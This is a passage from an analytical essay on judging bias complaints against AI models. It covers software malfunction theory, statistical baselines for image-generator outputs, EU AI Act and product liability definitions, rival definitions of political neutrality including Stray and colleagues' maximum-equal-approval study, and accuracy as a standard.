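Resnik thinks harmful bias in language models is unavoidable. People's writing reflects their prejudices as well as their grammar and knowledge, so a model that learns the patterns of that writing will learn the prejudices too.

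He illustrates this with three statements about nurses in present-day America: a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Being a healthcare worker is part of what the word "nurse" means. Wearing blue is merely common among nurses, and using it to guess who is a nurse does no harm. The dress is also statistically informative, but a guest at a party should not assume that the woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than the man in a suit. Training on text supplies only frequencies, which don't show that the inference from the dress is off limits.

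Resnik expects post-training to reduce bias only up to a point. He cites work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models trained to avoid bias described African Americans in flattering terms when asked directly, but still showed prejudice against African-American dialect. Asking a model directly about a group may therefore miss the bias that a complaint alleges.

The argument gives a good reason to expect some harmful bias in any model trained on human writing. It goes too far if it means that a finished assistant has nothing to distinguish acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones, because raters and written rules supply some of that information, however imperfectly, after the initial training. The argument also cannot replace a complaint, because it does not identify which outputs of which product are wrong, or how wrong they are. The judgement that the party guest's inference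 is unacceptable is Resnik's own, as he recognises. He says that his case does not depend on any particular definition of harm, but a complaint needs one.

### Whether software can malfunction

Resnik also writes that there is "no bug to be fixed here", whereas people who complain of malfunction assume that there is one. Philosophers of technology have asked what it means for software to be broken, and some have concluded that, strictly speaking, software cannot be broken.

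*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes two ways an artefact can go wrong. It dysfunctions if it fails to do what it is supposed to do, like a screwdriver with a broken tip. It misfunctions if it does its job but also has an unintended and undesirable effect, like an oven that cooks well but damages the kitchen floor. In both cases, the specification and design determine what the artefact is supposed to do.

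Physical artefacts can fail one at a time, but every copy of a program contains the same instructions. If a programmer meant to multiply two numbers but typed a plus sign, every copy correctly adds them. The mistake is in the design, so no copy is worse than any other. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a copy of a program can neither dysfunction nor misfunction. A kind of software can misfunction, but only in comparison with another kind. Using it must typically produce a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it, and a comparable kind of software with the same function must be possible without that effect. Floridi and colleagues imagine a word processor that restarts whenever someone switches from a left-to-right language to a right-to-left one and indents the text. The fault is avoidable if a rival program does the same work without restarting.

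This account fits a general-purpose model fairly well. When a chatbot gives two people different answers to the same question, the sampling program has drawn different tokens from the same probabilities, and neither person has a faulty copy. A complaint that the model is malfunctioning is therefore nearly always a complaint about its design. The complainant has to find a specification that covers the behaviour in question, but none exists for most of what a general-purpose model does.

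The comparative test can help where the specification doesn't cover the behaviour. If other image generators of the same kind will draw a white veterinarian on request, a generator that refuses has a fault its makers could have avoided. But the products must have the same function, so a chatbot designed to be blunt does not misfunction merely because a rival is polite.

Floridi and colleagues do not count exhaust fumes as a misfunction so long as every comparable car produces them, and they expect that judgement to change as clean cars become available at similar cost. If Resnik is right that every large language model has some harmful bias, that bias is currently more like exhaust than like the floor-damaging oven. It may be a good reason to restrict a model or not to use it, but it would not be a misfunction. If one model is more biased than its rivals, the excess could count as a misfunction,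 since the rivals show that its developer could have avoided it.

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reject the conclusion that every software failure is either a hardware fault or a design error. In their view it presupposes that a program is self-contained and that its engineers completely control what the machine does. Modern software is too complex for engineers to find every fault, and many other people and programs are involved in making and running it. Its performance can therefore get worse without any broken hardware or design error.

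A hosted chatbot is a good example of what they mean. Its answers pass through filters, settings and sometimes a router, and the company can change any of these overnight, sometimes by mistake, so a complaint should give a version and a date. Danks and London want a claim of bias to consider its source, which matters a great deal for choosing a remedy. The five parts do not include a cause because, with so many components involved, an outsider can rarely tell whether the training data or the system prompt is to blame. If complainants had to identify the cause, most complaints would fail before anyone had looked at the behaviour.

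### One hundred pictures of a doctor

The hospital manager's result can be set against baselines like those in the earlier doctor example, this time with an allowance for chance. The counts are invented, and so are the shares of women among doctors used below. The 12 women in 100 pictures give an estimate of the rate at which the generator would draw women over a very long run. The usual simple formula for the uncertainty of such an estimate is

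p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed share and n is the number of pictures. With p = 0.12 and n = 100, the square root is about 0.032, and the interval runs from 5.6% to 18.4%. If the manager repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true long-run rate. A formula that works better for small counts, known as the Wilson interval, gives 7.0% to 19.8%.

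| Baseline | Women per 100 doctors | Difference in the sample | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National workforce | 40 | 28 too few | No |
| World workforce | 35 | 23 too few | No |
| Training pictures | 10 | 2 too many | Yes |
| Equal split | 50 | 38 too few | No |

The same 100 pictures show far too few women by three of the baselines and no detectable error by the other. Exact workforce figures are unnecessary, because the conclusion is the same for any workforce in which women hold more than about 20% of the jobs.

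The same count can be compatible with the official figures for one occupation and far below them for another. Suppose the request had been for an aerospace engineer and the generator had again drawn 12 women. The labour statistics that Danks and London cite put women at 7.8% of that workforce, which lies inside the interval, so the pictures would be compatible with it. They would still be 38 women short of an equal split. If the request had been for a speech and language pathologist, the same count would be 85 women short of the workforce figure. Somebody filing a real complaint would use the current edition of the statistics.

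A larger test can change the direction of the verdict. If the generator drew 1,200 women in 10,000 pictures of a doctor, the interval would shrink to between 11.4% and 12.6%, and chance could no longer explain why it drew a higher share of women than its training pictures contained. A critic's complaint of too many women and the hospital's complaint of too few could then both be accurate.

Whether a difference of 2 percentage points matters depends on the tolerance, not on the number of pictures. The hospital's contract allows 10 points, so the generator must draw women at least 30% of the time. The top of the interval for 100 pictures is well below 30%, so the breach is clear. If the count had been 25, the interval would have run from 16.5% to 33.5%, which includes 30%, and the manager would have needed more pictures before claiming a breach. The interval accounts only for chance, not for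 mistakes in judging who is a woman in a picture or for how the results might change if the requests were worded differently.

Each baseline in the table suits a different use. The national workforce suits a leaflet about the country's health service, and the world workforce suits an international textbook. A school that wants girls to consider medicine might reasonably ask for an equal split. The proportion in the training pictures is useful to a researcher checking whether the model exaggerates patterns in its data, but it is hard to think of a customer who would be entitled to images that match it. All of these people may give the same image generator the same prompt, "a doctor", which doesn't specify a baseline.

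### Narrower uses

Whether an output is a failure can depend on the product. Grimmelmann and colleagues give a school's AI history tutor as an easier case. They say it would fail at its job if it showed racially diverse Nazi soldiers, as Gemini did, even if a pupil had asked for such a picture. A general image generator does not have to refuse that request, because someone may want the picture for an alternative-history novel.

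Several of the five parts are easier to supply when the use is narrow. There is a product to name and a limited range of requests to test. The people involved mostly want the same thing, and the seller has usually promised it to them, which establishes the entitlement. The tolerance can also be stricter, because a school can demand near-perfect accuracy about who fought in which army without imposing it on novelists.

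Even the tutor's narrow purpose doesn't settle every question about its default behaviour. A teacher might want a deliberately wrong picture so that pupils can look for the mistakes, so the tutor's rules would have to specify whether teachers may override the default. A promise of historical accuracy also doesn't determine how much space the tutor should give to each cause of the First World War.

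Who is at fault for a failure also depends on the intended use. Danks and London describe a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh. Its training data may have no statistical bias if the car is meant for Pittsburgh, but the data are unrepresentative if it is meant for the whole United States, and that is the maker's fault. If somebody takes a car built for American roads to Britain, where people drive on the left, the main mistake is using it there. If the maker had sold the car for use worldwide, the same bad driving would again be a fault in the training.

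### Intended purpose and defect in EU law

European legislators rely heavily on intended use. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. (A provider is roughly whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name.) It defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. An inspector can therefore compare an AI history tutor with its stated purpose.

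The same article defines a general-purpose AI model differently, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition describes what the model can do but doesn't specify a task by which to judge it. Likewise, a general-purpose AI system, meaning a product built on such a model, is one that can serve a variety of purposes. The Act's definition of a serious incident mentions "malfunctioning", but Article 3 never defines that word. The definition instead lists results, such as a death, serious harm to property, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights.

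A general-purpose system still has an intended purpose, however. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal with systems that face stricter duties because they are safety components of regulated products or fall within a list of sensitive uses. On the Commission's reading, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable, and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses, intends those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The draft, published in May 2026, is not binding, and most of the duties concerned do not apply until December 2027 or later. Under the draft, a system's purpose depends on what the company tells its customers, and a complainant would look in much the same place for evidence of what they were entitled to. But the draft only covers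 which rules a system must follow and does not define a good answer to an open question.

In the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, the baseline is the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A product that lacks it is defective. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, its ability to keep learning, and the needs of the group it is meant for. A manufacturer can have to pay compensation even if it was not at fault. The directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

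The test therefore depends partly on what the public at large is entitled to expect, whatever the particular user hoped for, and it covers only safety. Under the Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, fitness for use is not the measure, so a chatbot that writes dull letters is not defective. The recitals also state that discrimination alone does not trigger liability. The damage has to be death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or to data that is not used for professional purposes. The hospital manager's complaint about pictures would fail under the Directive but could still succeed under the contract.

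If an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused damage of a kind the law covers, the court presumes a defect, and the manufacturer has to rebut it. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes. An AI assistant that deletes a family's only copies of its photographs when asked to sort them might be almost as clear a case. A wrong answer about the dose of a medicine is harder to classify, because the European Union treats AI systems as products but does not treat information as one. Courts will have to decide whether such an answer is a malfunction of the product or only information.

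Under the Directive, the existence of a better product is also not enough by itself to make an older one defective. Floridi and colleagues' test for misfunction depends on whether a comparable product could avoid the bad effect, so a chatbot might misfunction by their definition without being legally defective.

### The general chatbot

The general-purpose chatbot is the most common product built on these models and the hardest case. Grimmelmann and colleagues call its baseline, conducting conversations with users, hopelessly vague. A complainant can still be specific by limiting the complaint to one type of request. Someone who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol, a summary of a contract, or a picture of a white veterinarian supplies a purpose with the request, so a tester can collect a few hundred requests of that type and count the failures. A complaint about how the chatbot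 converts recipes from ounces to grams can be as precise as any complaint about the history tutor.

That leaves the requests that originally made people angry. If someone types "tell me about immigration", the request does not specify which facts or arguments should come first, and neither the chatbot's purpose nor the Directive's safety test determines the order. Two users who want different answers may each correctly name the object, behaviour, baseline and tolerance in their complaints, and will then have to argue about the entitlement.

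## Taking neutrality as the standard

Two users who disagree about what a chatbot should say about immigration may still agree that it should be neutral. That agreement usually ends when someone has to write the rule down, because people use "neutral" for several rules that call for different answers, so a chatbot can follow one exactly and still break the others.

### One question under five rules

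Suppose an American asks a chatbot whether Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. In an invented poll, 60% of Americans answer yes, 30% answer no, and 10% want a different minimum in each region. A developer who wants a neutral answer could adopt any of these rules:

| Rule | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to discuss the question |
| Equal space | Gives 75 words to the case for $15 and 75 to the case against |
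| Matching public opinion | Answers yes in about 60 of every 100 conversations, no in 30, and recommends regional minimums in 10 |
| Range of reasonable views | Sets out all three positions in every answer |
| Steering by the user | Argues for $15 if the user asks for a trade unionist's view, and against it if the user asks for a small employer's view |

Refusal treats both sides equally because it gives neither any information. It is easy to recognise, but Fisher and colleagues point out that it can keep useful information from people, such as a minority group asking about its rights. A model that refuses only one side's questions is also biased, even though each refusal looks neutral on its own.

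Anyone can check equal space by counting words, but somebody has to decide what the two sides are, and in this example that choice leaves out the people who want regional minimums. The rule can also produce false balance, which means presenting a poorly supported view as though it were as credible as a well-supported one. From 1949, a similar rule in the United States, the Fairness Doctrine, required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, many people believe that stations responded by avoiding controversial topics, so the rule may have led to something closer to refusal.

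Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, gave names and definitions to the other three rules. They call the matching of public opinion distributional pluralism. For a question x and a population G, the model should be as likely to give each answer y as a member of G would be:

P(y | x, model) ≈ P(y | x, G).

This is useful for simulating a survey. It is an odd rule for a chatbot, because each user gets a one-sided answer and only the developer, looking at thousands of conversations, sees the national mixture. Somebody must also choose the population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask who that would be for a product like ChatGPT. Even then, the population's opinions can only be estimated (*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2026).

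Post-training usually makes the match worse, as it did for the Qwen3 models. Sorensen and colleagues found this in nearly all the models they tested. On questions about world affairs and values, the distance between Americans' answers and those of Google's Gemma 7B rose from 0.36 before post-training to 0.52 after it, where zero is a perfect match.

Overton pluralism means describing the range of reasonable views. It is named after the Overton window, political scientists' term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if somebody can verify it conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic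 response contains every reasonable answer and no unreasonable ones.

That definition helps with false balance, since the chatbot need not set out an alternative to a correct answer. Someone still has to decide how much support a view needs. A 10% threshold would include regional minimums in the answer, but a 15% threshold would exclude them. The "or" in the definition also lets in a popular falsehood, unless the evidence against it is conclusive or the developer adds a further restriction. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they warned in 2024 that models did this poorly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model directly to write answers that meet the definition. An earlier system needed several models and another to merge their outputs.

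Under steerable pluralism, a model should faithfully reflect whatever perspective the user asks for. A model can change its answer when asked for a perspective and still misrepresent it. For example, many small employers support a higher minimum wage, so a chatbot that always has them oppose it is reproducing a stereotype. The developer must also decide which perspectives to allow. More fundamentally, steerable pluralism does not specify what the chatbot should do by default when the user names no perspective, which is the usual case.

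Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions. On the minimum-wage question, for example, a chatbot that sets out three positions every time gives an answer that nobody in the poll gave.

### Neutral aims, neutral effects and equal treatment

Political philosophers disagreed about the meaning of neutrality long before chatbots existed, mostly in debates about the state. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) distinguishes neutral intentions, neutral effects and neutral treatment. Good or indifferent motives are not enough to make conduct neutral. A government that makes the majority's religion official only to strengthen its own authority may have a neutral intention, since it need not believe in that religion, but it still favours one church. A developer that made its chatbot repeat the governing party's arguments purely to win contracts would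 likewise favour one party, even if it had no view on those arguments.

A shift in people's political opinions after they talk to a chatbot is a reason to look at what it told them, but does not prove bias by itself. A standard of neutral effects would require that talking to a chatbot not change anybody's politics. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, considers this standard because of an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which conversations with several models moved voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade. A developer could train that effect away, but Stray argues that the resulting model would have to stop people from changing their minds, by hiding facts or even lying. If one side has better arguments, hearing them ought to move some people.

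Patten prefers neutral treatment, under which the state helps or hinders rival ways of life equally. Giving each view equal space is a crude version of this for chatbots. It limits what the developer puts into the answer and leaves readers free to be persuaded.

### Why full neutrality may be impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why no AI system can achieve it. Valuing neutrality means valuing tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and doing nothing tends to help whichever side is stronger. Nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because nobody can fully observe a developer's intentions or predict an answer's consequences. There are also technical obstacles. People with opinions write the training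 data and rate the answers, and a model that is balanced on average may still give a particular user a slanted reply because it samples its words.

These reasons differ in strength. The difficulty of confirming neutrality matters for rules about intentions and effects, but much less for a rule about word counts. The fact that neutrality rests on values would defeat it only if its justification had to be neutral too, and Patten denies that it does. He calls neutrality a "downstream" value, one that people adopt for reasons that are not themselves neutral. For example, the United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. Similarly, a developer can present both sides of the minimum-wage debate because it thinks citizens should make up their own minds, and admit that this is a liberal opinion. Patten also holds that neutrality is a strong reason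 but can be outweighed by others, and that the state owes no neutrality to views that would deny other people the same fair chance.

The point about inaction is harder to answer. In *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Iwasa (2010) retells an example that Joseph Raz took from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. For Raz, being neutral means helping or hindering the parties to an equal degree, so the father is neutral in both cases, but the younger child may fairly complain. Neutrality and fairness are different, and sometimes there is no reason to be neutral.

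Raz also argued that it can be unclear what neutrality requires. Uruguay had no dealings with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose it could have supplied a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. Most people would say Uruguay was neutral if it stayed out and took sides if it began deliveries after the fighting started. But if withholding help counts as hindering, staying out was not neutral either. The same problem arises when a chatbot could cite a study that strongly supports one side of the minimum-wage debate and the user has not asked for studies.

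Fisher and colleagues take from Raz the idea that neutrality has degrees, so developers can at least approximate it. Iwasa instead reads Raz as arguing that the state cannot even approximate neutrality, because there are always several baselines that give conflicting results and no rational grounds for preferring one. The two readings are compatible once somebody has chosen a baseline. If the baseline is equal space, for example, 80 words against 70 is closer to neutral than 120 against 30. Raz's further claim that no baseline is rationally preferable is too strong, as the example of speed limits showed.

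The eight approximations that Fisher and colleagues propose apply at three levels:

| Level | Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model offers a related fact instead | The choice of fact can hint at an opinion |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all reasonable views | Long answers and false balance |
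| One answer | Output transparency | The model gives a biased answer and labels it | People may be swayed despite the label |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and similar topics alike | It ignores what a particular user needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | It may strengthen that leaning |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
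| All systems on offer | Neutrality through diversity | Developers offer models with different leanings | Users must know which model leans which way |

The list offers useful options, but the techniques do not all approximate the same kind of neutrality. Uniform neutrality requires giving a socialist and a libertarian the same answer, while reflective neutrality requires giving them different ones. Getting closer to one means getting further from the other, so a developer has to name the technique it has chosen before anyone can judge how well it has done.

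Fisher and colleagues tried to sort questions by how a model should answer them. In their scheme, questions about voting procedures and universal human rights should get a direct answer, and questions about contested political opinions should get a range of views. When they tested older models on questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several viewpoints 69% of the time. By the researchers' standard, Claude was hedging on settled matters. A government that rejects part of the Declaration would say Claude was right, so accusing a model of false balance means taking a position on which questions are still open.

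### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposed a definition that leaves much of this judgement to the people who disagree. In his 2025 version, an answer is neutral if as many people as possible on each side would say it fairly includes their view, with the same percentage approving on every side. He described it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made the definition precise and tested it. AI companies had by then published their own tests of political slant, and the White House had demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors.

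For a prompt x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) be the approval score that people on one side give the answer, and s₂(x, y) the score from the other side. Finding the neutral answer takes two steps. The first keeps only the answers on the Pareto frontier, a term from economics. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The second step picks the answer on the frontier for which the two scores are closest:

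y* = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|.

The scores below, for the minimum-wage question, are invented.

| Answer | Supporters of $15 | Opponents of $15 | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | No |
| Case for $15 only | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Case against $15 only | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Chatbot's usual answer | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 | Yes |
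| Both cases, equal length | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.01 | Yes |

Refusal has the smallest gap, but the first step eliminates it because both sides prefer several of the other answers. Of the remaining answers, the one that presents both cases has the smallest gap, so it is the neutral one.

The first step matters because equality alone is easy to achieve in a way that helps no one. Iwasa imagines three people who want −4, 1 and 6 units of some good. Supplying 1 unit gives one person exactly what they want and leaves the other two equally far from what they want. Supplying 1,000 units leaves all three almost equally far from what they want, in proportion, and helps none of them. A refusal that annoys everyone equally is useless in the same way.

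If answers can vary in small enough steps, and some please one side more and some the other, exactly one point on the frontier gives both sides equal scores. Stray and colleagues show that other measures of balance, such as the ratio of the scores or the lower of the two, then select the same point. With only a few answers to choose from, the measures can select different ones. Suppose one answer scores 0.90 and 0.70 and the only alternative scores 0.60 and 0.71. Minimising the gap selects the alternative, although it lowers one side's score by 0.30 and raises the other's by only 0.01. Maximising the lower score selects the original answer. The choice of measure made little difference in Stray and colleagues' data, but a standard that uses this definition should specify the measure.

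They argue for equality partly on grounds of fairness, since people who did not know which side they would be on would have no reason to make the rule favour either. Their practical argument is that neutrality in mediation exists to keep the trust of both parties, and that a chatbot everybody trusts is better for a divided country than separate chatbots for hostile camps.

### A test on 20 American issues

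Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans over values, including abortion, gun control, deportation and school vouchers. For each issue, they picked one survey question to sort people into two sides. They also took ten prompts per issue, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for the policy through neutral to strongly against it. One neutral prompt was "Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?", and one loaded prompt was a question about why affirmative action isn't racist.

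Each of the 200 prompts had eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. Most of these models have since been replaced by newer ones. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three answers, which were an argument for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer gave each side one short paragraph, in varying order, between a neutral opening and closing.

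The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each issue without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, which produced 208,152 ratings in total. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counted as 0, a neutral response as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. A score of 0.68 is an average rating a little short of "agree", and does not mean that 68% of people approved.

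| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the most equal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
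| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

The balanced answer did best by the definition. Its approval was 0.08 higher than that of GPT's default among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals. Grok's default was almost as even, but it reached the frontier on only one issue in 20, because another answer nearly always pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. On the remaining 40% of issues, some model's ordinary default was the most equal choice, so maximum equal approval is not the same as giving each side equal space.

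The definition identifies the best answer to a single prompt, but the study compared the eight kinds of answer across all ten prompts on an issue, because each answer had too few raters to assess separately (about 19, split between two sides). The results are good evidence that a balanced format tends to work, but much weaker evidence about any particular reply.

People gave the highest approval to answers that took their own side. Balanced answers reduced approval by only about 0.06 on average for each side, but the drop was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. That is plausible, but the two sides' arguments may have differed in quality even though their paragraphs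 were the same length. Participants' agreement that an answer was fair fell by 2% or less on average. Some people evidently thought an answer was fair but still liked it less, so a standard based on perceived fairness will show a smaller drop for balanced answers than one based on approval.

The study also gives a reason to define sides issue by issue. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main divide between liberals and conservatives, and most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. The models' leanings also varied by issue, which a single score for "liberal bias" would hide. Most of the defaults pleased conservatives more than liberals on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech.

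### Who counts as a side

Maximum equal approval still depends on a choice of baseline, made earlier, when somebody picks the issues, the country and the question that divides people into sides. Small changes in wording can matter. The study's survey question on student debt concerned cancelling $10,000 per borrower, but the positions shown to participants mentioned no amount, so somebody who would cancel $10,000 and no more could end up on either side. The choice of country may matter even more, since a question about government health care that splits Americans may be much less controversial in another country, and the same chatbot often serves both.

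Stray and colleagues reply that researchers could use data to identify the issues and sides instead of choosing them by hand. One method they suggest selects k positions so that every like-minded group making up at least 1/k of the population has a position that represents it. With four positions, the method guarantees this for groups of 25% or more. Guaranteeing it for a group of 5% would take 20 positions, which leaves seven or eight words for each in a 150-word answer. They accept that an answer can't include every view, and they would include a view because enough people hold it, regardless of how plausible it is.

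Once a minority counts as a side, its approval weighs as much as the majority's, so the 30% who oppose a $15 minimum wage have the same influence as the 60% who support it. But a group just below the cut-off has no guaranteed influence. The survey may also miss some of the people a policy affects most. One of the 20 issues was whether to relax child labour laws, and a poll of adults leaves out the teenagers who would do the work.

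Stray and colleagues consider the objection that treating unequal parties equally preserves the existing order. They reply first that powerless groups are often minorities, which their rule favours more than a headcount would. They add that openly backing the weaker side would drive the other side away, and that people often disagree about which side has the power. The last two points are persuasive for a chatbot meant to serve everyone, but the first applies only to groups that the survey has recognised as a side.

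### Approval, truth and objections to balance

Approval is also different from truth. Andrew Hall, who has studied how users perceive slant in chatbots, acknowledges in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article that users may see a factually wrong answer as neutral, or a correct one as not neutral. If half a country believed the moon landing was faked, the answer that both halves approved of most equally might well be one that avoided saying whether it happened.

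The authors' first reply is that they chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They add that most real controversies mix the two, and that each side will mark down misleading arguments from the other. They expect this to make answers more accurate but say that nobody has tested it yet. It should work best on errors that one side has a motive to notice, and it offers no protection against mistakes that both sides welcome or that no rater knows enough to spot. A developer who adopts maximum equal approval therefore needs a separate rule about facts.

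Some participants rejected the idea that there was a second side. One replied to a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Such complaints were rare. Participants strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers they read, and about a tenth of their comments on those mentioned false balance, or roughly 15 comments out of some 3,700. But approval scores measure only how many people object, so the low count doesn't show that the objectors were wrong. Someone who regards abortion as killing has a reason to reject a paragraph in its favour, and someone who regards a ban as an assault on women's freedom has a reason to reject a paragraph defending one.

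Stray and colleagues answer that a view with enough followers to cause a public controversy is no longer fringe, and that a faction shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They allow exceptions, such as incitement to imminent violence, but give no rule for identifying others.

They also do not claim that every AI should be neutral. They see good arguments for AI built for advocacy, and want a number of widely used, broadly trusted models to exist alongside it. That makes the standard easier to defend, because it applies mainly where somebody has promised neutrality or has a duty to provide it. A trade union's chatbot can openly argue for a $15 minimum wage without breaking such a promise, but a public library's chatbot that did so by default would probably breach the library's duty to serve people on both sides.

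## Taking accuracy as the standard

Maximum equal approval relies on a separate rule for facts, and some people would make that rule the whole standard. They think a chatbot should tell the truth, and that a developer who trains it to pursue another aim is interfering with it. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed treating some interference of this kind as deception. How well this approach could work depends on how far accuracy can determine a chatbot's answers.

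### Questions with a right answer

Accuracy gives a firm baseline when people can check the answer by a method that doesn't depend on their politics. For example, Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, regardless of who built the chatbot or who is asking. Models can still get such questions wrong. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, cites research in which a model could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A tester can call that failure an error without a theory of bias.

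ZwillGen also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. Accuracy rules out a list that includes Gandhi, because he was not American, but no fact makes Einstein more influential than Ford until somebody decides what counts as influence. Choosing among the remaining answers therefore requires another standard.

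Many other requests also can't be judged by accuracy alone. A chatbot that advises someone about a failing marriage can get divorce law wrong, but no reference book can show whether its advice to stay or leave is correct. A novelist who asks for a story in which the Soviet Union reaches the moon first is asking for a falsehood, and may still want the rocket to have the right number of stages. Two people who agree on every statistic about murder can disagree about the death penalty.

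Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue in a filing to the FTC that accuracy is a clear standard for software that diagnoses disease, where experts have labelled the correct answers, but a vaguer one for software that rates job applications. They call it "incoherent" as a standard for a language model's behaviour as a whole. They are right that no single figure can sum up everything a model does, but a count of errors on factual questions is still useful, as long as nobody presents it as more than a score on those questions.

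### Truth and the training data

Accuracy also has a technical meaning that is easy to confuse with truth. In the strictest technical sense, as the three organisations point out, a language model is accurate when its probabilities match those of the text it learned from. Suppose a collection contains many sentences that begin "From the moon, the Great Wall of China is". In this invented collection, 30% continue with "visible" and 70% with "invisible", which is the truth. Initial training tries to reduce the model's average loss,

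L = −Σ q(o) ln p(o),

where q(o) is the share of continuation o in the collection and p(o) is the probability that the model gives it. A model that gives "visible" a probability of 30% has a loss of about 0.61. One that gives it 1%, and so nearly always tells the truth, has a loss of about 1.39. Training would therefore push the truthful model back towards repeating the myth three times in ten. (A real model also uses the surrounding text, and may learn that the myth is rarer on astronomers' web pages.)

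Developers can use post-training to make the model favour the true continuation. Its answers then match the world better but the collection less well, which is why ZwillGen describes factual reliability as something developers build into a model.

Some governments also try to influence what the collection contains, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research group, describes in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). FDD's own study found that American models relied disproportionately on state-aligned media when they answered questions about international conflicts. FDD attributes this to the fact that these outlets publish a great deal, do not need paywalls and share their articles widely. A model can reproduce such sources faithfully and still give its users a government's version of a war.

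### Misleading people with true statements

A chatbot can mislead people without telling them anything false. Suppose a patient asks whether a new drug speeds up recovery from flu, and that in a trial, 300 of the 1,000 patients who took the drug recovered within three days, compared with 290 of the 1,000 who took a placebo. The chatbot replies, truthfully, that the trial was large, that 300 patients on the drug recovered within three days, and that doctors in 12 countries prescribe it. The patient will probably credit the drug with most of those recoveries, although only 10 more patients recovered that quickly on the drug than on the placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

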